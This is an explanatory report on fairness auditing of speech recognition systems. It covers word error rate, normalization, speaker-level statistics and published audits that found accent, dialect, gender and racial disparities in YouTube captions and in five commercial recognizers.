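# Accent and Dialect Disparities in Speech Systems as a Test Case for Fairness Auditing

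## How speech systems work and how their errors are counted

Speech technology includes software that turns speech into text or text into speech and, more recently, general-purpose AI models that take in speech and respond to it. People use it to caption videos, dictate medical notes, give commands to a phone and sit automated job interviews. How well it works often depends on the speaker's accent or dialect. For example, speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, tend to get worse transcripts than speakers of mainstream US English, the prestige variety that most benchmarks treat as the norm. Measuring such a gap takes care because the standard score for speech software is an average over words, which can look good even when the product is of little use to one group of speakers.

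### Recognizers

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the task of mapping a recording to the words the speaker said, and a system that does this is called a recognizer. The older design has several separate parts. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, estimates which speech sounds each slice of audio contains. A pronunciation lexicon lists the words the system can write, with one or more sound sequences for each. For example, lecture slides from Aalto University list two pronunciations of "preferred" that differ in a single vowel. A language model, trained on text, estimates how likely each next word is. In an example from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), a language model might give "fence" a 5% chance of following "the dog jumped over the". A decoder then searches for the word sequence that best fits the acoustic model, lexicon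 and language model together.

Each part can cause a different kind of error. The acoustic model is more likely to misidentify sounds when a speaker's pronunciation differs from the training recordings. A word outside the vocabulary cannot appear in the transcript, and the system tends to replace a sentence pattern that is rare in the training text with a more common one that sounds similar.

Newer recognizers are end-to-end, meaning that a single neural network converts sound to text. The best-known example is OpenAI's Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts that came with it (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). The supervision is "weak" because nobody guarantees that those transcripts are accurate (*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, 2025). Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio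 at a time. It first converts the sound into a spectrogram, which records the energy in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns the spectrogram into an internal numerical representation, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the audio and the text so far.

The network now stores what it has learned about pronunciation and grammar in the same set of weights. This makes a failure harder to trace to its cause and lets the decoder produce plausible text with little support in the audio. During development, Radford and colleagues noticed that Whisper inserted speakers' names, almost always the wrong ones, because many of the training transcripts included names. They corrected this with a short round of extra training.

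### Synthetic voices and audio language models

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems convert text into speech. Stanford's *Text-to-Speech (TTS) Overview*, a set of course slides, divides the work into two stages. Text analysis determines what to say, including how to read out "PG&E" and "20th" in "PG&E will file schedules on April 20th". Waveform synthesis then produces the sound. Some newer systems use language-model methods. The guide *SpeechLMs* describes one called LLaSA, which adds 65,536 audio tokens to the vocabulary of the text model Llama, each representing 20 milliseconds of sound. LLaSA predicts the next audio token just as Llama predicts the next piece of text. A voice-cloning system also uses a recording of a particular person, and it may reproduce the pitch and timbre of that person's voice better than the accent.

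An audio language model takes in speech and answers it, rates it or acts on it without needing a separate transcript. It converts the sound into tokens or other numerical representations and processes them together with text. In an older kind of voice assistant, a speech recognizer passes only words to a text model, so an accent can affect the answer only through transcription errors. An audio language model also receives the voice. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, that speech carries words, identity, accent and emotion in one signal. Withholding a label such as "Black" or "non-native" therefore does not prevent the model from relying on the speaker's group, which can often be inferred from the sound alone.

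### Accent and dialect

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that a group of speakers shares, and everybody has one. A dialect also has its own regular grammar and vocabulary. Saying "aks" for "ask", or dropping the last consonant of "hand", is a difference in pronunciation from mainstream US English. "She my sister" is a difference in grammar, because speakers of African American English (AAE) can omit the verb "be" where mainstream English would shorten it to "she's". "I be running" also differs in grammar, and it means that the speaker runs regularly, not that they are running now.

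A single sentence can contain dialect features of both pronunciation and grammar. In a recording from Princeville, North Carolina, a speaker says, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." A linguist who annotated it for Koenecke and colleagues marked three features of pronunciation, including the missing final consonant of "at", and two of grammar, "done changed" and the missing plural ending on "name". The sentence therefore has five features in 13 words, a dialect density of 0.38.

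The distinction between pronunciation and grammar affects what counts as a mistake. A recognizer that writes "ask" when the speaker said "aks" has made no mistake. If it writes "she's my sister" when the speaker said "she my sister", it has changed the sentence, but whether this is scored as an error depends on what the human transcriber wrote.

### Word error rate

The usual score for a recognizer is word error rate (WER). Scoring begins with a reference transcript, which a person has produced from the recording. A program lines it up with the machine transcript and finds the smallest number of word edits that would turn one into the other. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. The formula is

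WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference.

Suppose the ten-word reference is "she asked the nurse to call her brother back tonight" and the system outputs "she asked the night nurse to call her mother tonight". It has substituted "mother" for "brother", deleted "back" and inserted "night". Three errors over ten words give a WER of 30%.

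WER can exceed 100%, because N includes only the words in the reference, while the number of insertions has no upper limit. If a speaker says "call home" and the system writes "thank you for calling home", one substitution and three insertions are divided by two reference words, which gives a WER of 200%. Radford and colleagues report WERs of 103.4% for their largest Whisper model and 124.7% for a smaller one on Bengali recordings from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection of read speech. WER therefore can't be read as the share of words a system gets wrong, or subtracted from 100 to give its accuracy.

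A more serious limit of WER is that it counts every error equally. In an example from *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), mistaking the name "Patrick" for "Patricia" raises WER as much as mistaking it for "playing". *SMART* (2026) proposes a score based on meaning. It contrasts a dropped negation, which may reverse a sentence's meaning, with an added filler, which may change nothing, although WER counts each as one error.

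In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested how well word error rate (WER) reflects the clinical effect of transcription errors. A single substitution can invert the clinical meaning, as when "there is some extra bleeding" is transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with the machine transcripts and rated whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER tracked the ratings poorly, and so did the other standard measures, though those that compare meaning did somewhat better. The exact strength of the relationship is uncertain, because the material came from only 42 calls and the clinicians agreed on 79% of cases before they settled their differences. Still, the results are reason enough not to treat equal WERs as equal harm, since two groups can have the same WER while one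 loses more of the words that matter.

Before scoring, researchers normalize both transcripts by rewriting them in one style, so that formatting differences do not count as errors. Without this step, "$10000" scored against "ten thousand dollars" would have a WER of 100%. The rules that Radford and colleagues wrote for English delete "um" and "uh", expand contractions, change British spellings to American ones and write numbers as digits. On several test sets these rules cut WER by up to half, so style can account for much of a published score. Radford and colleagues warn that they developed the rules by inspecting Whisper's output, so the rules may favor Whisper over its competitors.

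Normalization can create or remove a gap between groups. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts, because no recognizer writes "aks", and replaced "gonna" with "going to" and "tryna" with "trying to" in both human and machine transcripts. Without the last rule, a recognizer's "trying to" for "tryna" would count as a substitution and an insertion, even though the transcript is usable. Rules that cover mainstream contractions but not a dialect's add errors only for speakers of that dialect. Human transcribers also follow different conventions about what to write down, which is a separate possible cause of a gap.

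### Averages, groups and gaps

Suppose that 95% of a recognizer's users get a WER of 5% and the other 5% get a WER of 40%. If everyone says the same number of words, the overall WER is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 6.75%, which makes the product look good. If the maker then lowers the majority's WER from 5% to 4%, the overall WER falls to 5.8%, even though the other users still get 40%.

The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, or reporting results for each group separately. It only works if the test set contains the group, and popular test sets can leave out speakers who are hard to transcribe by design. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how the makers of LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobook readings, ran an existing recognizer over all the speakers. They put roughly the half with the lower error rates into a "clean" portion and the rest into "other".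 The clean half also has accents closer to US English. The best recognizer around 2023–4 had a 1.4% error rate on the clean portion, measured on speakers whom earlier software already transcribed well.

For the same period, Jurafsky and Martin give 16.2% on CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection of transcribed interviews with Black Americans. Dialect explains at most part of the gap between 1.4% and 16.2%, because reading aloud is easier to recognize than conversation. The same list has 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A fair comparison needs two groups who speak in similar situations and are recorded with similar equipment.

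Even within one dataset, comparing groups by a single trait can mislead. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed Fair-speech, a set of voice commands from 593 paid speakers. The WER for men was about twice that for women when speakers were grouped only by gender, but the men were far more likely than the women to be Black. When Herron and colleagues compared men and women of the same ethnicity, age group, first language and economic background, the consistent gender gap disappeared, while the disadvantage of Black speakers remained. Ethnicity was a confounder, a factor that differs between the compared groups and could itself produce the gap.

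Researchers can state a gap in absolute terms, as a difference in percentage points, or in relative terms, as a ratio or a percentage of some baseline. In the invented example above, before the improvement, the minority's WER is 35 points higher than the majority's, or eight times as high. Herron and colleagues note that studies often use the average over the whole dataset as the baseline instead; by that formula, the same data put the minority's WER 493% above average.

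The choice between absolute and relative gaps matters most when recognizers improve. If one group's error rate falls from 20% to 4% and another's from 10% to 2%, the absolute gap shrinks from ten points to two, but the first group's error rate is still twice the second's. A company can truthfully report the smaller gap, and a critic can truthfully report the unchanged ratio. Absolute gaps are closer to what a user notices in a page of text, while relative gaps show whether the groups have improved proportionately, so careful auditors report both groups' error rates to let readers calculate either gap.

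### Why speakers are the unit of evidence

Speech datasets often contain many words from relatively few people. A recognizer's errors on one person's speech tend to be correlated, because if it misinterprets that person's vowels in one sentence, it will do so in others. Ten thousand words from five speakers therefore provide much less information about a group than ten thousand words from 500.

A group's average WER depends on whether it is calculated over words or over speakers. Suppose one speaker says 900 words at a WER of 10% and another says 100 words at 50%. Pooling all the words gives 14%, while averaging the two speakers gives 30%. Pooling is the convention, but it gives more weight to people who say more. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first and then across the speakers in a group. The choice can change a study's conclusion. *Phoneme-identity depth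 profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), a study of recognizers adapted to speech affected by motor disorders, found that one model did better with one adaptation method than another when words were pooled. When each of the six speakers counted equally, the advantage was no longer clear.

Having only six speakers also limited what *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* could establish. Even if all six had shown a difference in the same direction, its exact test could not have returned a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real difference) below 0.031. Correcting for three hypotheses raised that minimum to 0.094, so no result could have met the usual threshold of 0.05.

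How many speakers are enough? Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number needed in each of two groups:

n > 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, σ is the spread of WER from speaker to speaker, and z₁ and z₂ are constants that set the tolerance for false alarms and for missed gaps. For a gap of 10 points, a spread of 15 points and the usual constants of 1.96 and 0.84, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group. Halving the gap to 5 points quadruples the number to about 141. Recording more speech from the same people helps only a little, because it makes the estimate for each person more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between people.

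A reported gap also needs a margin of error, and the common tool for that is the bootstrap. The analyst treats the dataset as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it at random, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. For a comparison of groups, the items should be whole speakers:

1. From each group, draw as many speakers as it contains, with replacement, and keep everything that each drawn speaker said.
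2. Compute each group's WER and the gap between them.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the gaps. The range that remains is a 95% interval.

Many studies instead resample single utterances, as though each came from a different person. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured the effect by simulating error counts for two recognizers with a true difference of half a point, using 3,000 utterances in correlated blocks. A 95% interval should contain the true difference about 95% of the time. With blocks of 30 utterances and strong correlation, intervals from resampling single utterances contained it 41% of the time, and those from resampling whole blocks 96%. Even with a weak correlation of 0.05, the single-utterance intervals contained it only 78% of the time. On real meeting recordings,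 the whole-block interval was about twice as wide as the single-utterance one. Liu and Peng compared two systems on the same speech, not two groups of people, but the same reasoning applies because resampling single utterances treats repeated evidence from one person as independent in both cases.

Some recent studies still resample utterances rather than speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) did so in its test of nine recent recognizers. For Granite-Speech-8B, it reports a WER on Fair-speech of 12.1% for Black speakers (interval 11.4% to 12.9%) and 7.6% for white speakers (interval 6.2% to 8.9%). The difference may well be real, but the intervals are probably too narrow. For Whisper-large-v3, the interval for Indian-accented English runs from 9% to 44%, which the paper attributes to episodes in which the recognizer wrote text that nobody had said. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition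 Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) acknowledges that, with few test speakers, its utterance-level intervals mainly describe uncertainty about the sampled utterances. Resampling whole speakers, as *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) does, avoids the error, and mixed-effects regression can also handle it by estimating speaker-to-speaker variation directly. Neither method corrects for confounders, so if one group had worse microphones, the measured gap would still be misleading.

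### Audits and two kinds of harm

A fairness audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently. The system's maker may run one, with access to the training data and real users' speech. Outsiders may also run one, usually by submitting recordings and examining the system's output.

Lin and colleagues divide the possible harms into allocative harms, in which a group loses a service, an opportunity, money or safety, and representational harms, in which a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. For designing an audit, the distinction between serving a person worse and judging a person worse is more practical.

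People are served worse when the product works less well for them, so they repeat themselves, correct captions by hand, change the way they talk or give up. WER by group measures much of this, within the limits described above.

A system that rates, ranks or advises people may respond less favorably to some of them because of how they sound. Word error rate (WER) cannot detect this, since the system may recognize every word correctly. A matched-guise test checks for it by presenting the same words in different accents or dialects. A difference in judgment can be attributed to the accent or dialect only if the recordings match in other respects, such as sound quality and speaking rate.

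The two harms can also worsen each other. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that commercial recognizers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews. If such a candidate gets a low score, the cause could be transcription errors or a scoring model that penalizes the accent or phrasing. An auditor can separate these causes by scoring the interview again from a correct human transcript. Any part of the score gap that disappears came from the recognizer.

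## YouTube's automatic captions, audited in 2017 and 2026

Outsiders cannot inspect the Google speech recognizer that generates YouTube's captions, but they can compare the captions with what the speaker said. The linguist Rachael Tatman did this in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (2017) to test whether the captions were equally accurate for men and women and for speakers of five varieties of English.

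### The accent-tag study

A comparison of dialects needs speakers of known origin who all say the same words. Tatman found them in "accent tag" videos, an internet craze that grew out of a dialect survey by the linguist Bert Vaux. Participants say where they come from, read a set list of words such as "caramel", "lawyer" and "pecan", and answer questions such as what they call gym shoes. Tatman scored only the word list, because the answers differ from person to person.

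She searched YouTube for "accent tag" or "accent challenge" together with the name of a region, and kept only videos with automatic captions. Her sample had 80 speakers, with eight men and eight women from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. A phonetically trained listener checked the captions by hand. In 2016, Larson's *Research shows gender bias in Google's voice recognition* described an early version of the study that covered about 1,500 words in 50 videos. The final data cover 2,467 words, or about 31 per speaker.

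Tatman calculated a WER for each speaker and fitted a mixed-effects regression on dialect and gender, allowing for variation between speakers and between years. The year mattered because YouTube captions a video soon after upload, and its recognizer was improving between 2011 and 2016, when these videos were uploaded. Leaving out either gender or dialect made the model fit significantly worse (χ² = 31 for gender and 14 for dialect, both p < 0.01). The captions were less accurate for women than for men, and for Scottish speakers than for Americans or New Zealanders.

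The paper shows these results only as charts, but Tatman (2017), in *Modeling the Perceptual Learning of Novel Dialect Features*, her doctoral dissertation, lists the number of correct words for every speaker. Averaging the speakers' error rates gives the following:

| Region | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 41% | 32% | 37% |
| New England | 55% | 30% | 43% |
| New Zealand | 62% | 28% | 45% |
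| Georgia | 49% | 44% | 47% |
| Scotland | 56% | 61% | 59% |
| All regions | 53% | 39% | 46% |

Most of the gender gap comes from New Zealand and New England. The Scottish disadvantage falls mainly on men, since women from New England had nearly the same error rate as Scottish women, and women from New Zealand had a higher one. In Tatman's regression, the gender gap also varied by dialect. But each combination of region and gender includes only eight people, so a few unusual recordings could change the pattern.

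The average WER of 46% is not representative of ordinary captions, because the list consists of words that people pronounce in several ways, and a word read on its own gives the recognizer's language model no context. YouTube could still transcribe the list accurately from a clear recording. To test whether women's higher pitch caused the gender gap, Tatman recorded one American woman reading the list into a headset microphone in a quiet room. She shifted the pitch up and down by as much as 60 Hz and uploaded all seven versions. YouTube made nine errors in 434 words, about 2%.

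The recognizer made so few errors that the test could hardly have detected an effect of pitch. It may have improved by then, but it could transcribe the list accurately when someone read slowly and carefully into a decent microphone. Differences in microphones, background noise and reading style could therefore explain much of the variation among the accent-tag videos.

The regression could not rule this out. Tatman included a speaker effect partly to control for recording quality, but each speaker had only one error rate, so no model could separate the effect of a poor microphone from that of a voice that is hard to recognize.

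Tatman attributed the dialect gap to unbalanced training data, but could not test this without access to Google's data. She argued that neither a small population nor wealth explained Scotland's higher error rate, because New Zealand has fewer people, a similar income per head and a lower error rate.

### A second test on a read passage

Later the same year, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) compared YouTube's captions with a Microsoft recognizer on four varieties of American English. The recordings came from an online archive that helps actors learn dialects, and every speaker read the same passage. The dissertation's detailed account lists 39 speakers: 11 from Alabama, eight from California, eight from Michigan and 12 who spoke mainstream US English.

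YouTube's word error rate was lowest for speakers of mainstream US English and for white speakers, and the differences by dialect and race were both statistically significant (p < 0.05). Bing's average error rate was also lower for these two groups, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.21 for dialect and 0.36 for race). Neither system's error rate differed significantly by gender.

The Bing result does not show that the system treated dialects equally. Bing returned transcripts for only 36 of the 48 recordings that Tatman sent, and many of those broke off early. She therefore ignored deletions and divided the other errors by the number of words in the machine transcript, a measure that does not penalize a system for dropping words. Bing's error rates also varied more between speakers, with a standard deviation of 18 points against YouTube's seven. Tatman estimated that a study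 would need at least 24 speakers per dialect for an 80% chance of detecting a dialect effect as large as YouTube's, but she had between eight and 12.

Differences in speaking clarity and recording quality could also explain YouTube's dialect gap. All 12 speakers of mainstream US English were voice professionals, such as actors and voice coaches, who spoke very clearly and generally had better recordings. Tatman acknowledges this but argues that it cannot explain the gap by race, because she did not know the professionals' race and left them out of that comparison. However, the test she reports has 4 and 34 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to five groups and all 39 speakers, so the professionals were probably included as a group of unknown race. Most of the Black speakers also came from Alabama, which makes race hard to separate from region. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues reported stronger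 evidence of a racial gap after testing five commercial recognizers on many more speakers.

### Why the gender gap disappeared

Little stayed the same between the two studies except the captioning service:

| | Accent-tag study | Read-passage study |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 80 YouTube users | 39 people from an archive for actors |
| Varieties | Five, from three countries | Four, all American |
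| Speech | Isolated words | Connected sentences |
| Recordings | Home videos | From kitchens to soundproof booths |
| Captions made | Over five years | Within a few minutes |
| Most accurate for | California | Mainstream US English |
| Least accurate for | Scotland | California |
| Gender gap | 14 points, against women | None reliable |

The second sample may have been too small to show a gender gap for Bing, but it was probably large enough for YouTube, because YouTube's error rates varied much less between speakers than in the accent-tag videos. With a standard deviation of seven points, 17 women and 22 men are enough to detect a gap of about six points, by the formula in the previous section, so a gap of 14 points would very probably have shown up.

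The change in regions is a better explanation. The second study had no speakers from New Zealand or New England, where the gaps had been 33 and 25 points. California was the only region in both studies, and its original gap of nine points was small enough that it could have been chance, with eight speakers of each gender.

Tatman blamed background noise. On The Vocal Fries Podcast, she said that women tend to speak a little more quietly than men, so recordings of women made in the same room contain more noise relative to the voice. This is plausible, but neither study measured noise.

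Later evidence is consistent with her account but doesn't prove it. In *Fair or Fare?* (2024), Dubois, Holliday and colleagues ran talks by 846 TED speakers through seven captioning and videoconferencing platforms. All seven transcribed women more accurately than men, by 2.1 points on YouTube. TED talks are professionally recorded, so a quieter voice should matter less. But they are also carefully rehearsed, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that women may speak more formally in such settings. In 2016, Google responded to Tatman's early results by saying that its own research had found a 10% lower WER for female speakers.

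YouTube's accuracy again varied between dialects in 2026, but no specific comparison between dialects was replicated. Accuracy for speakers from California went from best to worst, and nobody from Scotland took part. The original evidence had been stronger for a gender gap than for a dialect gap, so its strength did not predict which result would be replicated. Small p-values from one collection of videos cannot show that gender or dialect caused a difference, or that the difference will appear in other recordings.

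### Spanish captions in 2026

Spanish is an official language in 21 countries, but YouTube offers only one setting for automatic Spanish captions. In *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, Jimenez and Kern (2026) tested this setting on speakers from seven Latin American countries.

Jimenez and Kern used two public collections of speech with human transcripts instead of searching for videos. The Mexican recordings were TEDx talks, while those from the other six countries came from a crowdsourced collection of mostly scripted sentences. The researchers joined the recordings for each country and gender into files of about half an hour, with five-second pauses between sentences. They uploaded these files as videos with a black screen, downloaded the captions and compared them with the transcripts sentence by sentence. The test covered 278 speakers and 2,147 sentences.

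Besides WER, they calculated the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, and "entity recall", the share of distinct words in the reference transcript that also appear in the captions.

| Country | Women, men | WER | WER ignoring capitals | Character error rate | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | 5, 0 | 16% | 12.0% | 5.8% | 0.89 |
| Mexico | 36, 69 | 18% | 15.5% | 10.5% | 0.91 |
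| Peru | 18, 20 | 20% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.85 |
| Chile | 13, 18 | 22% | 13.8% | 7.9% | 0.84 |
| Colombia | 16, 17 | 22% | 14.4% | 7.3% | 0.84 |
| Venezuela | 11, 12 | 22% | 14.5% | 9.2% | 0.82 |
| Argentina | 30, 13 | 24% | 15.4% | 7.4% | 0.81 |

Jimenez and Kern conclude that the captions serve Argentinian speakers worst and Puerto Rican women best. Gender made almost no difference overall, with a word error rate of 20% for women and 21% for men.

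The six-point gap in WER between Mexico and Argentina disappeared when Jimenez and Kern ignored capitalization. The main WER counts a word as wrong even if the caption and the reference differ only in capitalization, and the Mexican transcripts are entirely in lowercase, which leaves fewer chances for this kind of mismatch. With capitalization ignored, Mexico's WER was slightly higher than Argentina's, and all seven countries fell between 12.0% and 15.5%. The published figures for Mexico are also inconsistent, since the overall WER of 18% is lower than both the women's 19% and the men's 20%.

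The remaining differences may have more to do with loudness than with dialect. Jimenez and Kern also fitted mixed-effects regressions, and in the model with country alone, Puerto Rico's WER was eight points below the baseline country's and Peru's was three points below. Adding recording loudness halved Puerto Rico's advantage, and neither difference remained significant. Louder recordings had markedly fewer errors, and loudness predicted WER better than any other factor in the study. Loudness depends on the microphone and recording settings as well as the voice, so the result echoes Tatman's suspicion about noise.

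These regressions cannot establish how Mexico compares with Argentina. The tables give no estimate for Mexico, which is supposed to be the baseline, but they give none for Argentina either. The Mexican recordings also differ from the rest in more than dialect, since they are public talks rather than scripted sentences and are roughly twice as loud on the study's measure.

The result for Puerto Rico comes from five women recorded outside the island. Jimenez and Kern suggest that Puerto Rico's ties to the United States may have given it more weight in YouTube's training data, but five speakers are too few to support that explanation. They also note that the largest gap between Spanish dialects, eight points, is much smaller than the 25 points they attribute to Tatman's comparison of Scotland and California. They acknowledge that YouTube may have improved since 2017, but the smaller gap could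 also be due to the change from isolated, deliberately difficult words to whole sentences.

### The price of found recordings

All these audits used found data, which are recordings people had made for some other purpose. This makes an outside audit cheap. Tatman didn't need to recruit speakers, use a studio or get Google's cooperation. Found data also meant that her speakers were real YouTube users with ordinary equipment, and that she scored captions viewers had seen. She published her data and code so others could check her calculations.

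An auditor who relies on posted videos cannot control who speaks. Some people who post accent videos may exaggerate their accents, and people without a camera or an interest in their own accent never enter the sample. Background information is often missing too. Tatman did not know her speakers' age, class or race, and Dubois and colleagues had to assign race and some other labels partly from how people looked and sounded.

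Auditors can remove differences between versions of the recognizer by uploading every recording at about the same time, but the captions will not be the ones viewers saw. Differences between microphones are harder to deal with, because recording quality may vary between groups in ways the auditor cannot hear or measure precisely.

Small samples limit what an audit can detect. With 16 speakers per dialect and a standard deviation of 15 points, close to the figure for Scotland and California in the accent-tag videos, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. The 22-point gap between Scotland and California is large enough, but the 10-point gap between Georgia and California is not. A small study that finds a significant gap also tends to overestimate it, because only large estimates reach statistical significance.

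Sample size also affects how companies respond. In 2016 Google told Larson that Tatman's early results were hard to address because the sample was relatively small and the sampling method unclear. When Dubois and colleagues shared their results from 846 speakers, YouTube replied that the findings were in line with its internal testing.

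## Five commercial recognizers tested on Black and white Americans, 2020

Tatman and Kasten's comparison by race used 39 speakers, and most of the Black speakers came from Alabama. Koenecke and colleagues ran a larger test, in which recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribed recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. All five systems had nearly twice the word error rate (WER) for Black speakers as for white speakers. The researchers then tried to find out whether the words, the grammar or the sound of the speech caused the gap.

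### Two sets of interviews

The Black speakers' recordings came from CORAAL, the public collection of interviews introduced earlier. Koenecke and colleagues used three of its sites: Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American town in North Carolina; Rochester, a mid-sized city in western New York; and Washington, DC. The white speakers' recordings came from Voices of California, a collection of interviews that Stanford linguists are building across the state. The study used its recordings from Sacramento, the state capital, and Humboldt County, a mostly white rural area.

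The researchers used generally clear recordings of interviews with adults and extracted from each the longest stretches in which only the interviewee spoke. Each snippet had to contain at least five words, begin and end at a natural pause, and last between five and 50 seconds, because some of the systems could not process longer files. This left 4,445 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers.

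Before scoring the transcripts, the researchers standardized spellings such as "tryna" and deleted filler words and expletives, which some systems write down and others leave out. They also deleted the human transcribers' notes marking unintelligible passages, which appeared in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of the Californian ones. Excluding those snippets gave nearly identical results, as did excluding snippets with place names that recognizers misspell, such as "Humboldt", which often came out as "humble".

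Age and gender also affect error rates, so the two groups had to be similar in both. Koenecke and colleagues matched snippets by propensity score, which here is the estimated probability that a snippet comes from one racial group rather than the other. They estimated it with a regression on the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They then paired snippets from the two groups with nearly equal scores and discarded the rest. The two snippets in a pair may differ in length or speaker age, but the groups as a whole have similar distributions of age, gender and length. The matched data had 2,141 snippets per group, 19.8 hours in all, with an average length of 17 seconds and an average speaker age of 45.

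Matching discarded more than half of the snippets and nine of the white speakers. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, criticize matching for throwing away informative data and propose a regression that keeps every recording and adjusts for age and gender. Neither method can account for traits that researchers leave out, which in the 2020 study included region and recording equipment.

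### The error rates

The tests ran in late May and early June 2019, according to the New York Times' *There Is a Racial Divide in Speech-Recognition Systems, Researchers Say* (2020). Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft sold their recognizers as online services, while Apple's was free but the researchers had to build an iPhone app to use it, according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*. The companies do not disclose whether assistants such as Siri and Alexa use the same technology, so the results apply to the tools that software developers could use.

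| | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (best overall) | 27% | 15% | 12 | 1.8 |
| Apple (worst overall) | 45% | 23% | 22 | 2.0 |
| Average of all five | 35% | 19% | 16 | 1.8 |
| Men, average of all five | 41% | 21% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Women, average of all five | 30% | 17% | 13 | 1.8 |

The best system had a higher word error rate for Black speakers than the worst one had for white speakers. Apple's tool may have been at a disadvantage because it produced text while the audio was still playing, while the others apparently processed the whole snippet first. The gap between Microsoft's two error rates is ten percentage points smaller than Apple's, but the ratio is almost the same.

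The recognizers made more errors on men's speech than on women's in both groups, the reverse of what Tatman found in the accent-tag videos. The gap was 11 percentage points among Black speakers and four among white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues point to earlier research in which men spoke more informally in conversation, with shorter, more reduced pronunciations.

The paper reports standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3 points for the two overall averages, which are too small. With 73 independent Black speakers, a standard error of 0.4 points would mean that speakers' error rates typically differed by about three points, but the median error rate was 20% in Rochester and 38% in Princeville. The standard errors make sense only if each group's 2,141 snippets are treated as independent evidence, even though the average speaker contributed 29 snippets in the Black group and 51 in the white group.

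Liu and colleagues simulated this mistake with two groups of 100 speakers that had the same true error rate. It produced a statistically significant gap in 17% of trials when speakers differed moderately and 43% when they differed more, instead of the expected 5%.

The racial gap is too large to be explained by chance, even after correcting for repeated speakers. If speakers of the same race differ from one another by 15 points, a generous assumption, the standard error of the gap is about three points and a 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 22 points. The size of the gap is therefore much less certain than it appears from the published figures.

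### Transcripts too poor to use

For each snippet, Koenecke and colleagues averaged the five systems' WERs. The average exceeded 50%, their suggested limit for a usable transcript, for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers'. The share of unusable transcripts was thus about 14 times as high for Black speakers, while their average WER was less than twice as high.

This is because 50% lies far out in the tail of the white speakers' results but much closer to the middle of the Black speakers'. Suppose that the error rates for each group's snippets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14 points, centered on 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. The 50% limit is 31 points above the first center and only 15 above the second, so about 1.3% of white speakers' snippets and 14% of Black speakers' would exceed it, a ratio of more than ten. The real figure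 for Black speakers was 23%, which suggests that their results were also more spread out than this model assumes.

For someone who needs a record of a court hearing, this measure is more informative than the average, because one unreadable answer can do more damage than a few wrong words in every answer. But nobody asked readers whether a transcript with a WER of 50% was useless, and a different limit would give a different ratio. The measure also averages five recognizers, which no customer does. The ratio also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. For white speakers, 98.4% of transcripts were usable, compared with 77% for Black speakers, which is a ratio of 1.3. The difference is 21 points whichever one counts.

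### Dialect density

Not all Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), and those who do use its features to different degrees. If the dialect causes the errors, people who use more of its features should get worse transcripts. To test this, Koenecke and colleagues drew 50 snippets at random from each CORAAL site, and a linguist measured each one's dialect density, the number of AAE features per word. The Princeville sentence quoted earlier, with "it done changed name", has a density of 0.38, twice the average for the town.

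| Place | Speakers | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento | 17 white | – | 18% |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | – | 15% |

The three Black communities rank in the same order in both columns. In Rochester, where speakers used few dialect features, the recognizers did almost as well as in Sacramento. Higher dialect density also went with higher WER across the 150 snippets. A gap between racial averages can therefore hide large differences within a group, and a test with Black speakers only from Rochester would have found hardly any gap.

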